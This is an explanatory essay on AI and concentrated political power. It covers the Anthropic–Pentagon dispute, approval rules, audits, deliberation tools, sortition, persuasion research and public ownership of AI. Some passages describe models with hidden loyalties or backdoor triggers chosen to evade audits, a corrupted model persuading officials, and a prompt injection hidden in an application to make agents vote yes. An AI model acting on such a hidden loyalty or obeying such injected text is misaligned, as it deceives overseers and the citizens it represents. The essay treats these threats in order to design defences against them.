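The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic told the court that it then dropped all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the Pentagon responded that private vendors shouldn't dictate how it used technology it had bought.

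On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

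The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it and given it no chance to respond beforehand. According to Mondaq, she also thought the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked, which Anthropic could easily have explained.

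On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling didn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

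The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

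Both sides could claim to be defending democracy. Voters elect a president, not a company like Anthropic, to command the army. But what is lawful can change quickly when the government's own lawyers interpret the law, and Anthropic was refusing to help with two of the things that most worry people who fear AI-enabled coups. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law. Until it does, the appeals court's reasoning is a problem for law-following AI, because if built-in restrictions can make a model a supply chain risk whatever the developer's motive, a model that refuses illegal orders might be one too.

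Refusal was also expensive. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. The company could afford the loss because it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A small supplier that depended on military contracts would probably have given in.

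### Approval by several office-holders

A country could require several people to approve the most dangerous uses of AI, rather than trusting the AI to refuse. For example, an army's robots might operate inside the country only if three of five officials enter their own codes. The five might be the defence minister, the head of the army, the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice.

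Suppose each official has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order, because of bribery, threats or loyalty to the president, and a 10% chance of blocking a lawful one, perhaps by being impossible to reach. If they act independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Who must approve | Chance that an illegal order goes through | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 20% | 10% |
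| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five officials is better than relying on one official, both for stopping illegal orders and for letting lawful ones through. Requiring all five to approve almost rules out an illegal order, but it would also block 41% of lawful orders, and an army would soon get rid of such a rule.

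The benefit depends on the officials failing independently. Suppose all five rely on the same AI model to tell them whether an order is lawful, and somebody has corrupted the model so that it persuades them all to approve. If the chance of this is 15%, and the risk is otherwise 5.8%, the total risk is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.058, or about 20%, which is no lower than with one official.

If a president appoints all five officials, the same problem arises even without AI. Nixon couldn't make Richardson obey, but he could keep going down the chain of command until he found someone who would. So the officials need to owe their jobs to different people, and the president shouldn't be able to replace them quickly. The rule also has to be part of the robots' software, because whoever controls the software can ignore a rule that exists only on paper.

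### Strong models for legislatures and courts

Officials outside the executive can judge an order better if they have AI as good as the president's. Budgeting offers a precedent. Until 1974, Congress relied heavily on the president's staff for estimates of what policies would cost. After a fight with Nixon over money he refused to spend, it created the Congressional Budget Office to produce its own. A rule for AI could similarly give the legislature's research staff and the courts each new model on the same day an executive agency gets it, with enough computing power to use it properly.

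A strong AI model can't make up for missing documents. A legislative committee that wants to know whether a surveillance programme is legal needs to see the programme's instructions, which the executive may classify. Better AI would help the committee ask sharper questions and spot contradictions in the answers, but a government can still refuse to answer, so legislatures also need some way to force disclosure, such as the power to withhold money.

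Congress hasn't always wanted independent advice. It set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technology to its members, and stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers. Giving the opposition its own access would help, because it has more reason to look for wrongdoing than a majority that supports the president.

If a government department uses AI to file a 2,000-page defence, a judge with a good model can find the relevant passages in minutes. But she has to know that the model isn't leaving anything out, and if the same company supplies the department's model, both models may miss the same things. Giving courts their own copies of a powerful model would also create more places to steal it from, so people who think AI should stay in few hands for safety would want judges to use it through a secure service.

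### Audits for secret loyalties

None of this works if the AI that legislators and judges use secretly serves somebody else. Auditors can look for a secret loyalty by testing a model in many situations, searching its training data and examining its internal workings. Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without access to its training data or internal workings.

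This result is encouraging for auditors with full access but discouraging for others, such as a ministry that rents a model over the internet and so has the same limited access as the fourth team. The test was also easier than a real audit would be, because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody had tried very hard to hide it.

Testing a model's behaviour is unlikely to be enough to find a secret loyalty. If the model acts on the loyalty in only one situation in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of triggering it. A careful plotter would choose a trigger that testers would never think of, such as a phrase he planned to use on the day of the coup.

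An audit also covers only the version of the model that the auditors saw. A ministry can check that it is running the same file by comparing digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters the file. But developers update their models every few weeks or months, and new instructions can change how an agent behaves without any change to the model. Re-auditing after every update would be slow and expensive, so ministries might reasonably use older models for sensitive work. A thoroughly tested year-old model is probably better than a new one for handing out housing benefit.

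### Several suppliers

If a government buys AI models from several companies, a hidden flaw in one model affects only part of the government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies be able to switch suppliers without rebuilding their systems, and that they give different models the same task and compare the answers. Officials can then investigate the cases where the models disagree.

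Using several AI suppliers is a poor substitute for honest officials, though it helps when officials are already hard to corrupt. In the example of the five officials, suppose each is 20% likely to approve an illegal order anyway, and any supplier's model has a 5% chance of being corrupt, in which case it wins over every official who uses it. If all five use one model, the risk that the order goes through is 10.5%. If two use one company's model, two use another's and the fifth uses a third company's, the risk is slightly higher, at 10.9%. A single corrupt model now wins over at most two officials, but the plotter has a good chance of finding a third among the others. If each official is only 5% likely to approve anyway, splitting the suppliers cuts the risk from 5.1% to 2.2%.

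Suppliers may also be less different than they look. They train on much of the same text and, allegedly, sometimes on one another's answers.

Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also lets the government switch to another when a company refuses a request on ethical grounds. When Anthropic refused to remove its last two limits, the Pentagon had an alternative the same day. If legislators want those limits to hold, they have to apply them to every supplier.

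### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can rarely see what happens inside an AI company before it releases a model, when a small group would have exclusive use of it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the leading companies, and committed Anthropic to the proposal. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The US has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now keeps at least two at almost every working plant, where they can walk around whenever they like, read records and talk to staff. An evaluator with similar access to an AI company could do more than test models for dangerous abilities. They might notice that a tenth of the company's computing power was going to a project only the chief executive could see, or that somebody had switched off the logs for one group of agents.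 Such evidence would help far more in uncovering a model's secret loyalty than anything a customer could learn from the finished model.

A nuclear inspector works for the government and has legal authority, but a company can ask an evaluator it has invited to leave, and the evaluator may have signed an agreement not to discuss what she saw. Evaluators may also come to see things as their hosts do, which is one reason the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its inspectors to another plant after seven years. Many of the people qualified to evaluate advanced AI have worked for AI companies or would like to.

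Government inspectors would be harder to send away, but they should report to a bipartisan legislative committee as well as to the president's staff. Otherwise only the president would learn which company had the most useful system and who controlled it.

### The law in late 2026

Most laws on advanced AI deal with accidents and misuse. California's law on the largest models, in force since January 2026, makes their developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a governor's bloodless takeover of the state with a company's help wouldn't qualify.

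Two parts of the Californian law are relevant to the concentration of power. Large developers have to send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally, so someone outside the company learns something about systems the public can't use. The law also started work on a plan for a public computing cluster, which could give universities and small companies some independence if the legislature pays for it. The maximum fine is only $1 million per violation, less than eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate Axios reported in September.

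New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and bans them from using it in ways that discriminate. The law helps individuals who have been treated unfairly, but it doesn't limit how many jobs a company automates or how much power its owners gain.

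The White House accord deals more directly with who controls the companies. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A board committee with real authority could restrain a chief executive who wanted to use his company's models for himself. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would choose somebody to oversee it. That person would answer to the president, so the accord offers no protection against an alliance between a president and a company.

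The European Union has the strongest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI would be about $2 billion. The Commission's code of practice for the most capable models asks developers to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale manipulation could help someone win or keep power, but concentrated power isn't on the list. The EU deals with dominant companies mainly through competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which are about markets more than governments.

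The EU's AI Act also covers agencies that use AI to decide who gets public support. They will have to keep logs and make sure that trained people can overrule the system, and the person affected will be able to ask for an explanation. Robodebt's victims needed these protections. In July, however, the EU postponed the rules for such systems until December 2027. The act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so each member state has to decide who should command its army's robots.

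## Giving citizens a say and an economic stake

Audits, tribunals and evaluators can catch officials and AI companies that break the rules, but they don't let people decide the rules or provide an income if machines take over most jobs. Some reformers want to give citizens more say, for example through assemblies where AI helps people find agreement. Others want to give them a share of the income from AI. Both would be easier to set up while governments still need people's work, so it matters whether they would last once that need was gone.

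### How the Habermas Machine works

In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the rules for sharing out donated kidneys were unfair. Patients, doctors and advocates helped write new ones, which won wide praise but took 20 years to complete. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a trade-off between participation, equality and careful thought, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. An election includes everyone and counts them equally, but requires little thought. Members of a small assembly can think carefully, but almost everyone else is left out. An online forum is open to all, but well-organised groups tend to dominate it.

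Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to ease this trade-off and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

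Usually five people discussed a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each had five minutes to write a paragraph in private. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The machine counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the drafts that did best. The participants ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner, again in private. The machine used the criticisms to write new statements, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

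Suppose two people want to lower the voting age for all elections, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to lower it only for local elections, which is everyone else's second choice. The local-elections draft beats each of the others by three votes to two in a direct comparison, so it wins although only one person liked it best. However, it can win only if the model generated it as one of the drafts.

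Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by randomly choosing one member of each six-person group to mediate and offering them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs and had no criticisms to work from, so a professional might do better. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while people took minutes.

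The groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change among another set of people, who read one another's opinions without a mediator. Minorities made up 29% of the participants on average, and their weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements from the AI had caused the shifts and found none. But the assembly heard no experts, and the AI can't check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may end up agreeing on them.

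### Objections and later experiments

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, that people may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective and misunderstood how it worked. But its designers make political choices, such as how to count the predicted votes, and few participants would notice if somebody changed the counting rule. Tessler and colleagues point out that a different rule could give minorities more weight.

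Other critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* objects that the procedure reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't want discussion steered towards consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democracy depends. Two neighbours who argue face to face about a planned hostel will at least have met, even if they still disagree. But shy people may write things they would never say in a meeting.

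Later experiments give a mixed picture. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. AI models joined the live chats as facilitators but didn't significantly improve agreement. Participants still preferred having them, mostly because they felt more included, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than without them. The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Each discussion lasted only five minutes, and the models were ordinary chatbots with instructions, so the experiment doesn't contradict the earlier one. It does show that people can prefer AI facilitation even when it influences their decisions.

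AI may also serve minorities worse as groups grow. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well several models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority views less well than the rest. Using AI to help a minority speak up is also delicate. In an experiment with 96 people, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that counterarguments written by AI made discussions more balanced and people more satisfied. When the AI instead passed on messages from members with less power, those members took part more but felt less safe.

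AI might help group deliberation more if people use it before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups whose members had first thought the issue through with an AI converged most in the later discussion. The researchers caution that a change of opinion might come from good thinking or from steering by the AI.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

Taiwan has gone further than most countries in using citizens' advice on AI. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking for views on scam advertisements, many of which used AI-generated videos of celebrities. It then picked 447 people to discuss the problem online in small groups, with AI helping to run and summarise the discussions. The participants wanted advertisers to prove their identity and platforms to be liable for losses from scams. In July the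 legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both kinds of rule. This was an easy case, because almost everyone in Taiwan opposed the scams and the companies that would pay were mostly foreign.

AI companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. About half of the resulting principles matched the company's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's, and was equally good at language and maths. Anthropic didn't release that model, but it later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability, to the rules for Claude. Companies can run such exercises without anyone's permission, and they can drop the results when they train their next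 model.

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot from the whole population. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour people who are ambitious, well connected and good at campaigning. She argues that bodies chosen by lot would solve problems better because their members would have a wider range of experience. A large assembly chosen this way is also likely to share the majority's view. If 60% of a country supports a tax on AI profits, an assembly of 150 random citizens has about a 99% chance of containing a majority for it. Money can't influence who is chosen, but it can influence the members afterwards.

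Carvalho wants to choose some legislators and minor officials by lot. He says government has to run things efficiently, which benefits everybody, and also settle conflicts between people who want different things. Randomly chosen citizens will probably be worse than experienced politicians at running things, but Carvalho thinks AI will help so much with efficiency that conflicts of interest will become the larger problem, particularly the conflict between most people and a small group connected to the AI industry.

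The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone outside a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would have to obey people they never chose and can't remove. The lottery also isn't perfectly random, because most people who are invited ignore the letter. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households to fill 110 places. Organisers can match the volunteers to the population by age or region, but they can't match them by willingness to spend weekends on politics.

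Carvalho's proposal also has a weakness, because new legislators with no staff of their own would rely heavily on AI advisers. A lobbyist can't know in advance whom the lottery will pick, but whoever controls the advisers will reach every legislator it picks.

Most citizens' assemblies only give advice. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed by 66% to 34% in a 2018 referendum, whose result the government couldn't ignore. Giving an assembly the power to call a referendum would usually require a constitutional change, so elected politicians would have to agree to give up some control. A later government could fill an assembly's staff with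 loyalists, cut its budget or ignore its advice without changing the constitution.

### AI delegates

Even a good AI mediator takes up people's time, because they still have to read, write and come back. To save that time, *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In 2018, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, similarly suggested that software representing each citizen could vote on every bill.

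An AI agent might learn a citizen's views by asking her questions, then vote for her on thousands of local decisions she would never have read about. It could also negotiate for her. But if she is a tenant with nowhere else to live, the agent can't credibly threaten that she will move out, so it may get her a better-written lease at the same rent.

Small errors in predicting people's views can change a result if most of them go in one direction. Suppose 51% of citizens support a proposal, and their agents misread 10% of supporters and 5% of opponents. The agents would record about 48% support, and the proposal would fail. If they misread 10% of each side, it would still pass. Agents built on one company's model are likely to share its errors, and a company with an interest in the result could introduce errors deliberately.

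*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines AI stand-ins for people who don't vote and finds that simple majority voting can be much more vulnerable to the stand-ins' mistakes than fairer voting methods. Outsiders could also manipulate AI representatives. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on "digital twins" that represent citizens' preferences, studies prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a developer seeking planning permission might hide a line in a 300-page application telling any agent that reads it to vote yes.

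People can already ask an AI model how to vote. Letting AI agents vote on their behalf would require new election laws, which parliaments could later repeal. A more serious problem is that a government could keep collecting the agents' votes after their owners had stopped paying attention, and claim that everybody had taken part.

### AI that persuades better than experts

Both assemblies and elections assume that people can hear arguments without the best-equipped speaker always winning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their June paper, compared how persuasive AI and skilled people are in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

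In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points that AI added |
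|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the AI still beat them by about four points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people.

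The AI won largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

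In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the baseline, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither group gave measurably more when asked again. Changing opinions may also do little to change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that led the most people to act, for example by signing a petition.

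The experiment's participants were paid to chat, and few voters would talk politics with a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes. But members of a citizens' assembly would spend hours with an AI meant to help them. An assembly could protect itself by limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages, which removed the AI's advantage in the experiment. It could also vote several weeks after the last AI session.

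Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI might help small charities compete with rich rivals, but could also give more power to the campaigns with the best systems. Even if everyone had the same systems, the companies that made them could decide which positions the systems would argue for. For example, a company could let its system defend every tax except a tax on AI companies, which would give it an advantage that voters couldn't see.

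### Taxing capital as wages shrink

A fall in wages would shrink governments' revenue unless they taxed capital more heavily. Suppose wages are 60% of national income, and the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, collecting 24% of national income. If wages fell to 20% of national income and the rates stayed the same, it would collect only 18%. Raising the rate on capital to 22.5%, still below the rate on wages, would restore the original revenue. That increase is manageable, but most of the money would now come from a small number of owners, who would have good reason to spend heavily to stop the tax, as billionaires did in California.

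Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy’s old bargain* argues that if AI turns wages into profits for its owners, governments will have to tax those profits. Carvalho warns that this would be hard for countries other than the United States, because the AI companies are American. Consumption taxes avoid part of the problem. A Danish firm that buys AI services from California pays Danish value-added tax on them. The firm can usually claim the tax back, and its customers pay it in the end. But an owner who reinvests nearly everything he earns pays very little consumption tax.

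One parliament can pass a capital tax, but owners can move their money elsewhere, so governments have tried to act together. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. In January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, and a year later the other countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main provisions. The agreement took most of a decade to negotiate, and within about four years it had become much weaker for the companies that matter most for AI. Governments therefore need these taxes in place before they depend on AI companies for revenue, since a company that pays a third of a country's taxes can bargain over the rate.

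### Public funds and dividends

A government could also own part of the capital and pay citizens an income from it. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed that every company above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of its value each year to an American Equity Fund. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

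A public stake in AI companies is easier to obtain while it is worth little. If press reports are right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenues total roughly $135 billion. A tenth of that, shared among American adults, would be about $50 each a year. A citizens' fund holding shares in these companies would matter only if AI took over much more of the economy, and by then the owners would have far more to lose from giving up shares.

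In 2024 Altman also suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of an AI model's computing power that they could use, sell or give away. This would give citizens something productive instead of cash, but they would depend on whoever ran the data centre, who could cut off a critic's share without affecting anyone else's.

Norway saves its oil income and spends it through the state, but Alaska pays people directly. Its voters approved a fund for oil revenue in 1976, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, cutting it from about $2,050 a person to $1,022. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature didn't have to follow the old formula.

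Governments have enacted smaller versions. A 2025 American law gives every American child born between 2025 and 2028 a $1,000 investment account. Britain introduced Child Trust Funds in 2005, worth at least £250 a child. A new government ended them for children born after the start of January 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them. This suggests that property in a person's own name is harder to take back than a promise of future payments.

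Companies can also voluntarily promise to share their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI developers commit in advance to give away part of any profits above an enormous threshold, such as 1% of world GDP. Only the company has to agree, and it has little reason to refuse while such profits seem unlikely. OpenAI made a comparable promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and said the rest would go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap about six years later, in its October 2025 restructuring, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company instead.

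### Board seats and public ownership

Shares bring income but not necessarily control. Carvalho gives an example in which one person buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten worth $1 billion each. The person then controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim to only about 30% of their profits. At Meta, special shares give Mark Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the stock. A public fund could own a large part of such a company and still be outvoted on every decision.

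German law gives workers seats on companies' supervisory boards, which appoint the managers. Workers elect a third of the board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where the shareholders' side breaks ties. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) that firms with worker seats invested more and paid about the same wages as firms without them.

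Board seats may help workers through a transition. In December 2024 Volkswagen agreed not to close its German factories right away and to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies. Workers' representatives held half the seats on the supervisory board, but around 100,000 workers had also gone on strike, and the strike would have been much weaker if robots could have done their work.

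The German thresholds count employees, so workers could lose their representation when they most needed it. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents until only 400 people remained would no longer have to give them any board seats. A law for AI would have to count revenue or computing power instead, and let the public elect the representatives once the workers had gone. Parliament would have to pass such a law over the objections of companies that could threaten to move abroad, and a later parliament could raise the thresholds.

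Governments can also own the infrastructure. Publicly owned utilities and cooperatives have supplied all of Nebraska's electricity since the late 1940s, partly because residents of each district elect the local boards that run them. The American government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A government that wants to buy into AI companies needs money and a willing seller, or a law that forces a sale. Public ownership is easy to undo, since a later government can sell, as Britain did with its telephone company in 1984, and buying back costs more.

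Public ownership could make concentrated power worse if a president, who already commands the army, appointed the managers of a national AI company. Ownership by states, cities or pension funds, with locally elected boards, would be safer than ownership by a ministry. But it would also be slower, and several owners might struggle to protect a model from theft.

### Would these reforms outlast citizens' bargaining power?

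A ruler with an automated army and an economy that runs without workers wouldn't need to respect any of these rights. He could cancel the public's shares, or let the assembly keep meeting and ignore its reports. Politicians sometimes ignore citizens even when citizens are powerful. In 2012, two-thirds of voters in an Icelandic referendum wanted a new constitution based on a draft that an elected council of citizens had written, but parliament never adopted one.

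Defenders of early reform reply that institutions can create new groups with the power and the motive to protect them. Social Security, the American public pension system, is a strong example. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) showed that older Americans became much more politically active as their Social Security payments grew, because the payments gave them time for politics and something to lose. When President George W. Bush tried to move part of the system into private accounts in 2005, Congress never voted on the plan, even though his own party controlled it.

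Alaska's experience partly supports the reply. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. After the 2016 dividend cut, voters elected a governor who promised full dividends. The legislature still hasn't returned to the old formula, but it has paid a dividend every year.

Sweden's experience shows how a plan to give workers an economic stake can fail. In the 1970s the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies transfer part of their profits each year, as new shares, to funds run by unions. Business owners fought the plan from the start because it threatened their control. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, after tens of thousands of owners and others had marched against it. A new government abolished the funds in 1992 with little resistance, since workers had no accounts in their own names and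 few of them felt they had lost anything.

These cases suggest paying adults regularly and in their own names, so that they notice a cut. Britain's Child Trust Funds lacked this protection because the people who would have received the money were too young to vote or not yet born. But pensioners and Alaskans won their fights in a country whose economy still depended on human work. This argument is therefore strongest for a transition, or for a future in which AI takes over only part of the economy.

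Once a government no longer depends on people's work, citizens would need control over something else it couldn't do without. An assembly chosen by lot could hold one of the codes required to use the army's robots at home. A president who wanted its approval would have to win over a new majority every time its members changed, although one corrupt AI adviser could persuade them for him. A citizens' fund could also hold voting shares in the company whose models run the ministries. The assembly's code and the fund's shares would need protection in software as well as in law, and engineers and soldiers would have to insist on that protection while they could still refuse to work.

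Timing also affects who will agree. Carvalho wants governments to act while they are partly behind the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it. A software engineer in 2026 can't be sure whether AI will make her rich or unemployed, so she has a reason to support a dividend. Founders and investors who already own large stakes in AI companies know much better where they stand, and the campaign against California's billionaire tax shows how quickly people in that position can organise.
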